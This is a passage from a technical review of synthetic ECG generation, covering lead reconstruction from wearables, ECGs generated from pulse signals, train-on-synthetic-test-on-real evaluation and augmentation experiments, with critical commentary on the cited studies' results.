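The one-step diffusion output scored higher than the six-step sample because it is an estimate of the average. Even a perfect sampler would score lower than the average on this measure, so the six-step version's lower score doesn't mean that it worked badly.

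In the more clinical test, Lomoio and colleagues took a classifier they had trained only on real twelve-lead ECGs and ran it unchanged on the rebuilt ones. They averaged the AUROC over five broad classes: normal, infarction, ST or T wave changes, conduction disturbance and hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle).

| Measured leads | AUROC, BiMa-ECGSR | AUROC, linear filter |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.818 | 0.780 |
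| II | 0.843 | 0.787 |
| I and II | 0.878 | 0.859 |
| I, II and V1 | 0.903 | 0.897 |
| I, II, V1 and V4 | 0.908 | 0.902 |
| All twelve (real ECG) | 0.912 | |

The fall in AUROC from 0.912 to 0.818 is large, and the fall for infarction was larger, from 0.924 to 0.770. Adding leads II and V1 brought the infarction AUROC back up to 0.914. Lomoio and colleagues conclude that much of the diagnostic signal can't be recovered from lead I. That is likely, but some of the loss could have occurred because the classifier had never been trained on smoothed, rebuilt traces. Training a classifier directly on lead I would help separate the two explanations.

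The generated ECGs preserved signs of rhythm and conduction disorders better. On a separate panel made up mostly of these disorders, the AUROC was 0.920 for ECGs generated from lead I, compared with 0.945 for real ECGs. In two outside collections, from the US state of Georgia and from China, the AUROC was about 0.03 lower for generated ECGs than for real ones. A single lead records the timing of every beat, so it contains most of what a doctor needs to recognise an irregular rhythm.

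With three or four measured leads, the AUROC in the outside collections stayed within 0.004 of the AUROC for the real ECGs, but the linear filter did nearly as well and is much simpler and faster. The neural network helps most when there are few leads, but its output is also least reliable then.

Lomoio and colleagues chose their example traces by accuracy, showing the one at the 90th percentile in each group and, in a supplement, the one at the 10th. The better examples closely followed the real chest leads, but the worse ones missed features in individual leads. No cardiologist read any of the ECGs.

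### Reading infarctions from rebuilt ECGs

WearECG, the system in *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, uses leads II, V1 and V5 to generate the other nine. In the small real-or-synthetic test described earlier, the three readers scored 52%, 44% and 44%.

Physicians also looked for infarctions in 55 generated ECGs, without seeing the originals:

| | Physicians said infarction | Physicians said no infarction |
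|---|---|---|
| Infarction | 26 | 0 |
| No infarction | 16 | 13 |

The physicians missed none of the infarctions (100% sensitivity) but cleared only 13 of the 29 people without one (44.8% specificity). The WearECG team describes this as a cautious pattern that often suits screening, and suggests that the physicians may have been deliberately careful or that the generator may have slightly exaggerated abnormal features.

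If the physicians were being cautious, they would have raised similar false alarms on real ECGs, and the generator did no harm. But if the generator added signs of infarction to healthy people's ECGs, it produced the kind of false detail that makes paired generation dangerous. Having the physicians read the same patients' real ECGs would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the team reports no such control.

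Mason and colleagues did include one. Three cardiologists looked for signs of a heart attack with ST elevation in original ECGs and in versions rebuilt from two or three leads:

| ECG | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.6% | 68.7% | 100% |
| Rebuilt from I, II and V3 | 81.4% | 62.4% | 100% |
| Rebuilt from I and II | 75.5% | 51.3% | 100% |

Here the cardiologists made the opposite error. With both the rebuilt and the real ECGs, they missed many infarctions but raised no false alarms. The comparison with the real ECGs shows that most of the misses were due to the difficulty of the task. Rebuilding the ECG from three leads made the cardiologists miss about six more infarctions in every hundred.

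Mason and colleagues also tested whether the three-lead version was at most 10% worse than the original, and the result supported this (p = 0.026). This is better evidence of similarity than a failure to find a difference, but a 10% margin is generous. Half the ECGs showed a heart attack and specificity was always 100%, so if the margin refers to accuracy, a 10-point loss would mean missing 20 more of every 100 heart attacks.

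The WearECG team also tested its generated ECGs with ECGFounder, a network pretrained on over 10 million ECGs. They kept that network fixed and trained a small final layer on the generated ECGs. On recordings from MIMIC-IV-ECG, the average AUROC was 0.833 for WearECG, 0.847 for real twelve-lead ECGs and 0.784 for the three measured leads alone. For acute infarction with ST elevation, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.843, 0.873 and 0.679.

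The gain over the three measured leads is consistent with the information argument, which limits only what an ideal reader could extract. ECGFounder may be far from ideal when most of the leads are missing. For example, its AUROC for left axis deviation from a single lead was 0.283. Reversing the scores would have raised it to 0.717, so the lead did contain useful information, but ECGFounder's scores ran in the wrong direction. Rebuilding the missing leads probably puts the existing information into a form that ECGFounder can use.

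Rebuilding a signal can also lose information. On PTB-XL, the AUROC for first-degree atrioventricular block fell from 0.838 with the three measured leads to 0.686 with the WearECG output, even though the PR interval is visible in the measured leads.

WearECG's comparison with real ECGs on PTB-XL is unreliable. The paper lists 24 AUROCs for real PTB-XL recordings, and 19 of them match those for MIMIC-IV-ECG to four decimal places. Two different groups of patients would almost never produce so many identical values, so the column probably contains a copying error.

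### An ECG from the pulse

Generating an ECG from a PPG signal is harder than generating one from a single ECG lead, because PPG records blood flow instead of the heart's electrical activity. *P2E-VQ* (2026) points out that similar pulses can accompany ECGs of different shapes. Its method therefore looks up pieces of real ECGs that accompanied similar pulses in the training data and gives them to a classifier as extra evidence, rather than trying to generate the patient's own ECG.

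*PPGFlowECG* generates an ECG using a flow model trained mainly on recordings from a large emergency department. In its real-or-synthetic test, five cardiologists judged 100 signals, and most scored near 50%.

The same five then looked for atrial fibrillation in 100 ten-second segments, half of which showed it. They used the pulse signal alone, the pulse with the real ECG, and the pulse with the generated ECG. The table gives averages across the five, ± the standard deviation.

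| Signals shown | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse only | 0.81 ± 0.13 | 0.68 ± 0.15 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| Pulse and real ECG | 0.89 ± 0.07 | 0.88 ± 0.09 | 0.93 ± 0.05 |
| Pulse and generated ECG | 0.87 ± 0.09 | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.88 ± 0.11 |

The generated ECG seems to have helped the cardiologists almost as much as the real one. Atrial fibrillation makes the heartbeat irregular, and the pulse already shows that irregularity, so the generator mainly had to convert it into a format that cardiologists know well. But the generated ECG can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Atrial fibrillation also removes the P waves, and a generator can learn to leave them out whenever the pulse is irregular. A cardiologist would then see two signs of the disease, although the generator only inferred the second from the first.

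Readers had slightly higher sensitivity but lower specificity with the generated ECG than with the real one. At these rates, if 20 of 1,000 people had atrial fibrillation, readers would detect about 18 of the 20 with either ECG, but false alarms would rise from about 69 with the real ECG to 118 with the generated one. With only five readers and such large standard deviations, the difference could be due to chance.

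The cardiologists could also skip any segment they couldn't interpret, and the skipped ones didn't count. If they had judged all 100, each average accuracy would be halfway between sensitivity and specificity, or about 0.77 for the pulse alone and 0.90 for the generated ECG. The reported accuracies are 0.81 and 0.87, so the cardiologists must have skipped different shares of the two groups, probably more of the atrial fibrillation segments when they had only the pulse. Without the number of skips, nobody can say exactly how much the generated ECG helped.

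For most other diseases, the generated ECGs carried little information. A classifier that used them had a macro-averaged AUROC of only 63.1% over six disease groups:

| Disease group | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation and flutter | 70.8% |
| Aortic aneurysm and dissection | 62.6% |
| Atherosclerosis | 62.2% |
| Atrioventricular and left bundle branch block | 61.9% |
| Chronic ischaemic heart disease | 60.8% |
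| Heart failure | 60.4% |

A model that used the pulse signal directly reached 57.2%. *PPGFlowECG* gives no result for real ECGs, which might not have scored very high either. As *PPG2ECG* notes, the labels in this collection are diagnosis codes for a whole hospital visit, and someone with atherosclerosis can have a normal ECG. Even so, an AUROC of about 62% for conduction blocks is poor, because doctors diagnose those disorders from the ECG itself.

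*PPG2ECG* compared its generator with PPGFlowECG and three others on the same emergency department data. The average correlation between the generated ECG and the patient's real ECG was 0.005 for PPGFlowECG and 0.19 for PPG2ECG. The three examples that *PPG2ECG* displays have correlations of 0.84, 0.90 and 0.93, far above its average.

Part of the problem may be timing, since a small delay can ruin the correlation without changing the diagnosis. Intervals within a heartbeat don't have this weakness, and they were wrong too:

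| Average error | PPGFlowECG | PPG2ECG |
|---|---|---|
| PR interval | 68.9 ms | 59.9 ms |
| QRS duration | 48.1 ms | 38.6 ms |
| QT interval | 32.5 ms | 29.3 ms |

The normal range for the PR interval is only 80 milliseconds wide, so an average error of 60 milliseconds makes the generated interval nearly useless for diagnosing first-degree atrioventricular block. This error is expected because the pulse wave comes from the contraction of the ventricles and contains little information about when the atria depolarised.

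### What this could do for wearables

Most diagnostic software is designed for twelve leads, but smartwatches record one and many hospital monitors only a few. The developers argue that reconstructing the missing leads would let doctors use existing software without waiting for new versions to be trained and approved for every device. Mason and colleagues also hope to speed up the diagnosis of heart attacks in ambulances and in places without a full ECG machine.

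The evidence for using generated signals is strongest for recordings that include two limb leads and at least one chest lead. On such recordings, existing software worked nearly as well as on real twelve-lead ECGs for the conditions tested, and cardiologists were only slightly less accurate at recognising heart attacks. The evidence also reasonably supports detecting rhythm disorders from a single lead or a pulse, although software trained directly on those signals might do just as well.

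The evidence doesn't support using a smartwatch's lead I to rule out an infarction, or measuring a PR interval on an ECG generated from a pulse. Displaying measured and generated leads in different colours could reduce the risk of misreading.

Even the best-supported uses need testing on real wearables. BiMa-ECGSR, WearECG and the network of Mason and colleagues all took their input leads from standard hospital ECGs, with trained staff placing the electrodes on patients who were mostly lying still. The WearECG team acknowledges that recordings from wearables are noisier, and that current consumer devices can't easily record leads II, V1 and V5 at the same time.

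## Classifiers trained only on generated signals

Software trained only on synthetic ECGs has diagnosed real patients less accurately than software trained on real ECGs. In a 2023 experiment on PTB-XL, the AUROC on real recordings fell from 0.93 to 0.84 when a diffusion model supplied the training data, and to about 0.6 when a GAN did. When a 2025 experiment retrained the same diffusion model, the AUROC was only 0.54. This test, called train on synthetic, test on real (TSTR), is the most relevant one for a hospital deciding whether to release synthetic recordings in place of its patients' own.

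### Four combinations of training and test data

Researchers can train a classifier on real or synthetic signals and then test it on either kind. Training and testing on real signals provides the baseline for the other three combinations. Train on synthetic, test on real (TSTR) measures whether synthetic signals can replace real ones as training data. Train on real, test on synthetic (TRTS) measures whether a classifier trained on real signals recognises the intended diagnosis in generated ones. Training and testing on synthetic signals measures only whether the generated signals are consistent with one another.

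Each combination misses some faults. Suppose that an infarction takes two equally common forms, each with an unmistakable sign on the ECG, and that three generators each have one fault:

- **Missing form:** the generator never produces the second form.
- **Ignored labels:** the generator produces both forms, but returns a healthy trace for 40% of the infarctions requested.
- **Ripple:** the generator draws a healthy heart every time and adds a faint ripple, which no real ECG contains, to each "infarction".

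With plenty of training data, half of it labelled infarction, the AUROCs would be:

| Trained on | Tested on | Missing form | Ignored labels | Ripple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic | Real | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Real | Synthetic | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Only TSTR detects that the form is missing. The classifier was not trained on that form, so it ranks the half of real patients who have it no higher than healthy people. The AUROC is therefore 0.75, the average of 0.5 for those patients and 1 for the rest.

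TSTR completely misses the ignored labels, even though 40% of the ECGs generated as infarctions show no sign of one. In the training data, every ECG with a sign of infarction is labelled as infarction, compared with only 29% of those without a sign (40 of every 140). The classifier therefore still learns to rank ECGs with the sign above those without it. A good TSTR score doesn't show that each signal matches its label, so it isn't enough to approve a set of ECGs for teaching.

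### Intensive care data in 2017

Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017) proposed TSTR and TRTS in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*. For TSTR, they split the real data into a training set and a test set, trained a GAN on the training set, and used it to generate a signal for each training label. They then trained a classifier on the generated signals and scored it on the real test set. They preferred TSTR to TRTS because mode collapse, which can cause a fault like the missing form above, doesn't lower a TRTS score.

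Their medical data came from 17,693 intensive care patients. For each patient, the GAN generated four hours of oxygen saturation, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, with one reading every 15 minutes. The classifier predicted whether each measurement would cross a danger threshold in the next hour. Across seven such tasks, the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.99 with real training data and 0.84 to 0.96 with synthetic data.

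The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) fell much further. It summarises what share of alarms are correct as the classifier catches more of the cases. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of patients who have the event, which was about 5% for high blood pressure. On that task, training on synthetic data lowered the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.87 and the AUPRC from 0.86 to 0.42. When an event is rare, even a small rise in the false-alarm rate among the many unaffected patients can produce more false alarms than true ones. Reporting only AUROC can therefore make synthetic data look better than it is for rare diseases.

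A generator that copied its training patients exactly would match the real data on TSTR, so Hyland and colleagues tried training with differential privacy. TSTR then gave AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.90. The generated series looked less realistic, but the team thought the flaws mostly didn't matter for these tasks. The privacy guarantee was weak because it allowed a failure probability of up to about 1%. A procedure that published each patient's record with that probability would also satisfy it.

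### SSSD-ECG against two GANs

Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff applied all four combinations to SSSD-ECG and two GANs, which they adapted to accept diagnostic labels. The GANs were WaveGAN*, based on an audio generator, and Pulse2Pulse, a design that a different team later trained on data from Brugada patients. They trained each generator on eight folds of PTB-XL, then used it to make a synthetic copy of the whole dataset with the same size and mix of diagnoses.

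The classifier was a neural network called XResNet1d50, trained on 17,441 ECGs and tested on 2,203. The table gives its macro-averaged AUROC over the 71 statements, which was 0.932 when both training and testing used real data.

| Generator | Train synthetic, test real | Train real, test synthetic | Train and test synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSSD-ECG | 0.840 | 0.943 | 0.982 |
| Pulse2Pulse | 0.597 | 0.708 | 0.995 |
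| WaveGAN* | 0.582 | 0.649 | 0.979 |

SSSD-ECG was far better than the GANs, but its ECGs were not a full substitute for real ones. When trained on its ECGs instead of real ones, the classifier ranked a healthy case above a diseased one in 16% of pairs on average, up from 7%.

Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff suggest that the GANs did badly because GANs tend to reproduce only part of the variety in real signals. Missing variety alone wouldn't lower the TRTS scores, so the GANs must also have often generated signals that didn't recognisably show the requested disease.

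Classifiers trained and tested on output from the same generator scored about 0.98 or higher for all three generators. Pulse2Pulse scored highest, but a classifier trained on its ECGs was barely better than guessing on real patients. Its signals must have differed clearly by label, but in ways that had little to do with real disease, like the ripple in the example above.

These scores are also too high for a faithful copy. Such a copy would include the same faint cases and doubtful labels as the real data, so it should score about 0.93 too. A score of 0.98 suggests that the generator has made the diagnoses easier to recognise.

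A classifier trained on real ECGs scored 0.943 on SSSD-ECG's generated signals (TRTS), slightly above the 0.932 it scored on real ECGs, which also suggests that the generated signals are easier cases. A classifier trained on these signals would have seen fewer difficult cases than occur in real patients, which is consistent with the score of 0.84 when it was tested on real ECGs (TSTR).

However, a difference of 0.011 is small, and many of the 71 statements have few test cases, so it could be due to chance. *ECG Synthesis via Diffusion-Based State Space Augmented Transformer* found the opposite order when it tested SSSD-ECG on 12 heart rhythms, with an AUROC of 0.940 on synthetic ECGs and 0.947 on real ones. Lai and colleagues provide better evidence for a lack of variety. They compared ECGs from all three generators with real ones from PTB-XL and found that the generated signals usually lay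 close to real ones but covered a much smaller part of the real range.

### Eight folds of synthetic ECGs against one real fold

Some newer generators have no published TSTR score to compare with these. Bondar and colleagues evaluated FlowECG by measuring distances between signals. *ECG Synthesis via Diffusion-Based State Space Augmented Transformer* reports only TRTS for its generator, DSAT-ECG, but acknowledges that the generator's samples can't completely replace real ones for training. *SE-Diff*, which used the larger MIMIC-IV-ECG collection, reports classification results for synthetic ECGs added to real ones.

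Sahoo and colleagues used PTB-XL to test whether synthetic ECGs could replace real ones in training. They trained classifiers on eight folds of synthetic ECGs, then added real folds one at a time. The table gives the AUROC on real test recordings for some of these steps.

| Training data | No real folds | 1 real fold | 2 real folds | 3 real folds | 8 real folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ECGs only | | 0.901 | 0.912 | 0.916 | 0.927 |
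| With eight folds from SSSD-ECG | 0.541 | 0.901 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.927 |
| With eight folds from MIDT-ECG | 0.640 | 0.902 | 0.911 | 0.919 | 0.928 |

A classifier trained on only one real fold, about 2,200 ECGs, scored 0.901, while one trained on eight times as many MIDT-ECG signals scored 0.640. Even the 0.84 from the 2023 experiment is lower than the score from one real fold.

When no real data was available, the 95% intervals for MIDT-ECG (0.55 to 0.73) and SSSD-ECG (0.47 to 0.62) overlapped, and Sahoo and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in their own test. They nevertheless say that MIDT-ECG substantially outperformed SSSD-ECG and that this shows the value of comparing spectrograms during training.

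The results in the table don't support their conclusion that MIDT-ECG can also serve as a "reliable drop-in replacement for real data" in uses such as pretraining and building models from small datasets. The mixed datasets matched the real ones because the real recordings accounted for nearly all of the performance. Adding eight folds generated by MIDT-ECG to one real fold raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

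### One generator with three different scores

The TSTR score for SSSD-ECG itself also varied, from 0.84 on PTB-XL in the original experiment to 0.54 when Sahoo and colleagues repeated it with the same training and test split. Their classifier scored 0.927 when trained on real ECGs, close to the original 0.932, so a poor classifier probably doesn't explain the gap. The retrained generator may have been worse, or the teams may have scaled the signals differently or stopped training at different points.

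Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff published their synthetic copy of PTB-XL, so another team could train its own classifier on those ECGs to test whether the problem was the retrained generator or the way the classifier was trained. A score near 0.84 would suggest the generator, and one near 0.54 the classifier training.

A third score comes from *Synthetic ECG Generation for Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning in Arrhythmia Classification* (Núñez, Arjona and Béjar, 2024), which tested SSSD-ECG alongside Time-Diffusion, another diffusion model, and Time-VQVAE, which builds signals from a limited set of learned pieces. The classifier had to recognise seven heart rhythms in PTB-XL, and each AUROC is an average over 25 runs. When the classifier was trained and tested on real data, the AUROC was 0.953.

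| Generator | Train synthetic, test real | Train real, test synthetic | Train and test synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSSD-ECG | 0.717 | 0.794 | 0.993 |
| Time-Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.940 | 0.996 |
| Time-VQVAE | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.936 |

Time-VQVAE had the lowest score on its own output but produced the most useful training data. That score, 0.936, was also the closest to the 0.953 for real data, which is consistent with its ECGs keeping more of the difficult cases. Anyone choosing a generator by its score on its own output, or by TRTS, would have picked Time-Diffusion.

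The classifier trained on Time-VQVAE signals had an AUROC of 0.891, but it identified the correct rhythm in only 73% of real ECGs, compared with 92% after training on real data. About 82% of the recordings used from PTB-XL have a normal sinus rhythm, so giving every ECG that label would probably have been more accurate than using the classifier trained on generated signals.

Some of this loss probably came from the mix of labels rather than the waveforms. Based on the published scores, the synthetic dataset appears to have had about equal numbers of each rhythm, although two of the seven have only 20 and 34 real recordings. A classifier trained on that mix will predict rare rhythms far too often. It did detect more of them, with average sensitivity rising from 62% to 68%, but the average share of its predictions that were correct fell from 65% to 39%. Matching the real mix of labels, as in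 the SSSD-ECG experiment of 2023, avoids this problem.

### Turning healthy heartbeats into infarctions

Battiston, Sassi and Rivolta reported a clearly negative result in *Evaluating the Quality of CycleGAN Generated ECG Data for Myocardial Infarction Classification* (Computing in Cardiology, 2024). A CycleGAN trains two generators together. Here, one turned normal heartbeats into infarction beats and the other did the reverse. Training penalises the pair if a beat that goes through both generators doesn't return to its original shape, so the method doesn't need recordings of the same person before and after a heart attack.

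The team cut PTB-XL recordings into 0.4-second windows, each containing a QRS complex and a T wave. They trained one CycleGAN for infarctions of the front wall and septum of the heart and another for inferior infarctions. A classifier then had to tell the two types of infarction and normal beats apart:

| Trained on | Accuracy on real beats | Accuracy on synthetic beats |
|---|---|---|
| Real beats | 89% | 81% |
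| Synthetic beats | 62% | 98% |

The 62% is better compared with the 89%, which is what real training data achieved on the same task. Training on synthetic data instead lowered the result by 27 percentage points. Battiston and colleagues compare the 62% with the 98% and infer that the synthetic beats vary too little, but the 98% mostly reflects how easy the synthetic beats were to classify.

The waveforms may not explain the whole 27-point gap. The classifier trained on real data had about 30,000 beats, while the one trained on synthetic data had only about 9,000. Two-thirds of the synthetic beats were normal, compared with one-third of the real ones, so training on them may have taught the classifier to label too many beats normal. The team also split the data at random and doesn't mention keeping each patient's beats in the same set. If beats from the same patient were in both the training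 and test sets, the 89% is too high.

Other evidence supports the negative conclusion. The average height of the ST segment differed between real and synthetic infarctions in most leads. The synthetic front-wall infarctions also had smaller waves and varied less than real ones. Battiston and colleagues conclude that the signals weren't good enough for augmentation, and that researchers can't simply apply a network designed for images to ECGs. TRTS alone would have made the signals look much better, because 81% is only eight points below the score on real beats.

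### What else affects a TSTR score

A TSTR score depends on the classifier as well as the generator, because one network may rely on a ripple or filtering artefact that another does not use. Núñez and colleagues chose their classifier's settings using real data and kept them for the synthetic data, which may have put the synthetic data at a disadvantage. *Conditional Generation of Medical Time Series for Extrapolation to Underrepresented Populations* (2022) argues for a classifier designed for a clinically relevant task, and uses one that can handle missing measurements. A generator could still rank differently with another classifier, and testing several would show whether the ranking is stable.

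Repeating the training also matters. In the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, the 95% interval was ±0.094 for classifiers trained only on MIDT-ECG signals and ±0.009 for those trained on one real fold. With an interval as wide as ±0.094, a single run could easily rank the wrong generator first. The 2023 SSSD-ECG table gives no intervals, so readers can't tell how much its scores would change with retraining.

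Averaging over many labels can hide complete failures. SSSD-ECG's average of 0.84 could mean that every statement lost about 0.09. It could also mean that 56 of the 71 statements lost nothing and the other 15 fell to guessing:

$$\frac{56 \times 0.932 + 15 \times 0.5}{71} \approx 0.84$$

In the second case, a hospital could use the synthetic data for most diagnoses, but the 15 failures might include the rare diseases for which it most needed more data. Reporting the results and the number of real test cases for each diagnosis would distinguish between these possibilities.

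TSTR can also miss systematic errors in the original labels, even though it tests on real recordings. If the test labels contain the same errors, the classifier's mistakes learned from the generated signals are scored as correct. The human checks on PTB-XL's test fold reduce this risk, but people who see a machine's diagnosis may accept it. Test labels based on other evidence, such as heart imaging, would be more independent.

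The choice of validation data also affects the score. Researchers usually save several versions of a classifier during training and keep the one that does best on a validation set. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff used synthetic validation data for the classifiers they trained on synthetic ECGs. An outside researcher with only the synthetic data would have to do the same, but this may select the version that has best learned the generator's quirks. Real validation data would probably give a higher TSTR score.

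The hospital that owns the real data has more freedom. Hyland and colleagues trained their GAN for 1,000 rounds, saved a synthetic dataset every 50 rounds, and chose one by how well classifiers trained on it performed. They used only three of their seven prediction tasks for this choice, because other researchers might use the data for unplanned tasks. A hospital could do the same before releasing its data, as long as it doesn't use patients from the final test to choose the dataset.

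## Adding generated signals to real training data

Adding generated signals has helped classifiers most when the training data included only a few dozen real examples of a disease. With hundreds or thousands of real examples, the gains have been small or absent. Few experiments compare generated signals with simpler methods, such as repeating the rare recordings, so it is often unclear whether the generated signals were needed.

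### Reasons for and against

In one experiment described below, the training data had 4,598 normal ECGs and 35 with atrial flutter, a fast, regular rhythm disorder of the heart's upper chambers. A classifier could reach about 99% accuracy on such data by labelling every ECG normal. Adding generated flutter ECGs would even out the numbers, and varying their heart rate, wave height and noise could make it harder for the classifier to memorise the 35 originals. Pretraining on generated signals may also reduce the number of real examples a classifier needs, because it already responds to P waves and QRS complexes when it starts training on real signals.

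However, a generator trained on the same 35 recordings can recombine their features but will rarely produce a form of flutter that none of them shows. A simulator can go further by using what cardiologists know about flutter, and a generator trained on a larger collection can add patterns from other patients.

Augmentation can also amplify label errors. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 normal ECGs and 50 labelled with a rare disease, but five of the 50 come from healthy people. Only 0.1% of the healthy-looking ECGs then carry the disease label (5 of 5,005). If a generator adds 4,950 ECGs with that label and faithfully reproduces the mix, about 495 of them will look healthy, and the share rises to 9% (500 of 5,500). Augmentation can also amplify patterns specific to the hospital. If most of the rare cases came from one ECG machine, the generated ones will show that machine's filtering too, and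 the classifier may learn to recognise the machine.

When only the rare class contains generated signals, a classifier can mistake the generator's artefacts for signs of disease. Adding generated normal ECGs to the training data reduces this risk.

### What a fair experiment needs

The classifiers should all be tested on the same set of real signals, and none of the patients in that set should appear in the training data of the generator or the classifiers. Each classifier needs the same amount of tuning and several training runs with different random seeds.

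The experiment also needs controls that use no generator. The simplest is oversampling, which means repeating the rare recordings until the classes are equal. Class weights do nearly the same thing by making each error on a rare case count more:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\,w\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a diseased ECG and 0 for a normal one, and $p_i$ is the classifier's estimated probability of disease. With 35 flutter ECGs and 4,598 normal ones, a weight $w$ of 131 gives the two classes equal influence. Both methods amplify label errors, as a generator does.

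The third control is ordinary distortion of real recordings. *HAT‐ECG*, which describes an arrhythmia classifier, adds slight random noise, rescales each signal by up to 5% and shifts it in time. In *RT-AFNet*, a study of atrial fibrillation, distorting only the recordings with the disease raised the classifier's F1 score from 80% to 97%, while distorting both classes reduced it to 3%. These swings are hard to trust, especially since the classifier that scored 80% had an AUROC of only 57%. But if distortion alone can change a score this much, an experiment that adds generated signals has to keep the distortion the same in every version.

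The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of diseased cases caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of cases missed. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the threshold. That matters here because balancing the classes inflates the classifier's probabilities. With a weight of $w$, a well-trained classifier reports a probability of 0.5 when the true probability is only $1/(1+w)$. In the flutter example, a threshold of 0.5 would flag every ECG with more than a 0.8% chance of flutter. Adding generated signals until the classes are equal has the same effect, so each version needs its own threshold, chosen on real validation data.

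### Pretraining on simulated heartbeats

Nonaka and Seita (2026), in *Boosting ECG Classification Performance by Pre-training with Synthesized Data*, used a simulator that needs no training data. It draws each heartbeat in lead II as the sum of five bell-shaped curves, one for each of the P, Q, R, S and T waves:

$$x(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} h_k\, e^{-(t-m_k)^2/(2s_k^2)}$$

Each curve's height $h_k$, position $m_k$ and width $s_k$ vary randomly between recordings, and slightly from beat to beat. The software uses hand-written rules to add signs of disease. For atrial fibrillation and flutter, it removes the P wave and adds a rippling baseline. For premature ventricular complexes (early beats that start in the ventricles), it widens some of the QRS complexes. In Wolff-Parkinson-White (WPW) syndrome, an extra electrical connection activates part of the ventricles early, so the software gives the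 QRS complex the slurred start known as a delta wave.

For each condition, ten kinds of neural network trained first on 5,000 simulated ECGs with the condition and 5,000 simulated normal ones, then on PTB-XL. The comparison networks trained only on PTB-XL. Both versions used class weights, random shifts and masking (blanking out parts of the signal), and each score is an average of five runs. This design is better than most because it includes two of the three controls.

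The table gives averages across the ten networks. AUPRC, unlike F1, doesn't depend on a threshold.

| Condition | Real cases in training | Real cases in test | F1, real only | F1, pretrained | AUPRC, real only | AUPRC, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial flutter | 35 | 12 | 0.665 | 0.851 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| WPW syndrome | 44 | 15 | 0.146 | 0.189 | 0.577 | 0.639 |
| Premature ventricular complexes | 659 | 206 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.946 | 0.955 |
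| Atrial fibrillation | 968 | 303 | 0.943 | 0.926 | 0.986 | 0.969 |

Nonaka and Seita report average relative gains in F1 of 33% for flutter and 31% for WPW. In absolute terms, F1 rose by 0.19 for flutter but only 0.04 for WPW, where it remained very low.

The best network trained only on real ECGs had an F1 of 0.22 for WPW. If it caught all 15 cases in the test set, that score would mean about 105 false alarms among the 1,437 normal ECGs. After pretraining, the same network scored slightly lower, and a different network had the best F1, 0.30.

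The threshold probably caused much of the problem. All the networks used 0.5, which corresponds to a true probability of about 1% given the class weights for WPW. The AUPRC of 0.577 shows that the networks ranked the ECGs much better than their F1 scores suggest. The formulas for F1 and AUPRC imply that a classifier with this AUPRC must reach an F1 of about 0.45 at some threshold. A better threshold could therefore have improved the WPW result far more than pretraining did, although finding one would be difficult with only 12 WPW cases in the validation set.

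The same calculation gives an F1 of at least 0.85 for flutter without synthetic data, and the average after pretraining was also 0.85. Pretraining did improve the ranking too, since AUPRC rose to almost 1. But the test set has only 12 flutter ECGs, so one missed case lowers sensitivity by about eight percentage points.

Choosing a better network would also have provided much of the benefit of pretraining. For WPW, the best AUPRC among the ten networks was 0.772 without pretraining and 0.779 with it. Three of the networks did worse with pretraining, including the one that had been best without it.

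For atrial fibrillation, one network caused most of the fall in AUPRC. Its scores varied so much between runs that at least one run probably failed altogether. Without that network, the average AUPRC was 0.987 before pretraining and 0.985 after, so the simulated ECGs made almost no difference.

### Generated ECGs for the smaller class

Lai and colleagues tested augmentation with DiffuSETS, their text-to-ECG diffusion model. They built separate classifiers for abnormal ECGs, atrial fibrillation and premature ventricular complexes, using 50,000 recordings from MIMIC-IV-ECG for each. The classes were uneven, by almost 15 to 1 in the worst case. They compared training on the original data alone, with class weights, and with generated ECGs added to the smaller class.

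On the original data, the classifiers for atrial fibrillation and premature ventricular complexes tended to label every ECG negative. Class weights helped these two classifiers but worsened the one for abnormal ECGs, whose classes were less imbalanced. Adding the generated ECGs gave the best overall results in all three tasks.

This is the most favourable result for a learned generator among the ECG studies here, but the baseline was too easy to beat. Even with a class imbalance of 15 to 1, the 40,000 training recordings would include about 2,500 from the smaller class. That should be enough to learn from, given that Nonaka and Seita reached an F1 of 0.94 for atrial fibrillation with 968 real cases and a single lead (though their classifier only had to separate atrial fibrillation from normal ECGs). A classifier that labels everything negative may still rank patients well and only need a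 lower threshold. Oversampling would have been a useful further control.

DiffuSETS was also trained on far more data than the classifiers, so the generated ECGs could pass on information from patients outside the 50,000. That is a legitimate advantage for a hospital that has the generator but not the recordings. A researcher who has the whole collection could add real cases from it instead, and the experiment doesn't show that generated cases would work as well.

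The test recordings came from the same collection. Unless the team kept them out of the generator's training data, the classifier could have learned some of their features from the generated ECGs. The labels were keywords from the written reports that guided the generator, so a systematic error in those reports would affect both the generated ECGs and the test labels.

### Interpolated ECGs for Brugada syndrome

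Saleh, Hadadi and colleagues (2026) deliberately limited the training data in *AI-ECG classification for Brugada syndrome*. They had ECGs from 176 patients with the Brugada pattern, 176 with right bundle branch block (which can look similar) and 352 with normal hearts. They used only a quarter for training, including ECGs from 44 Brugada patients.

To create more Brugada heartbeats, they used SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), which needs no neural network. It takes a real heartbeat $x_a$ and a similar one $x_b$ from the same class, and picks a random point between them:

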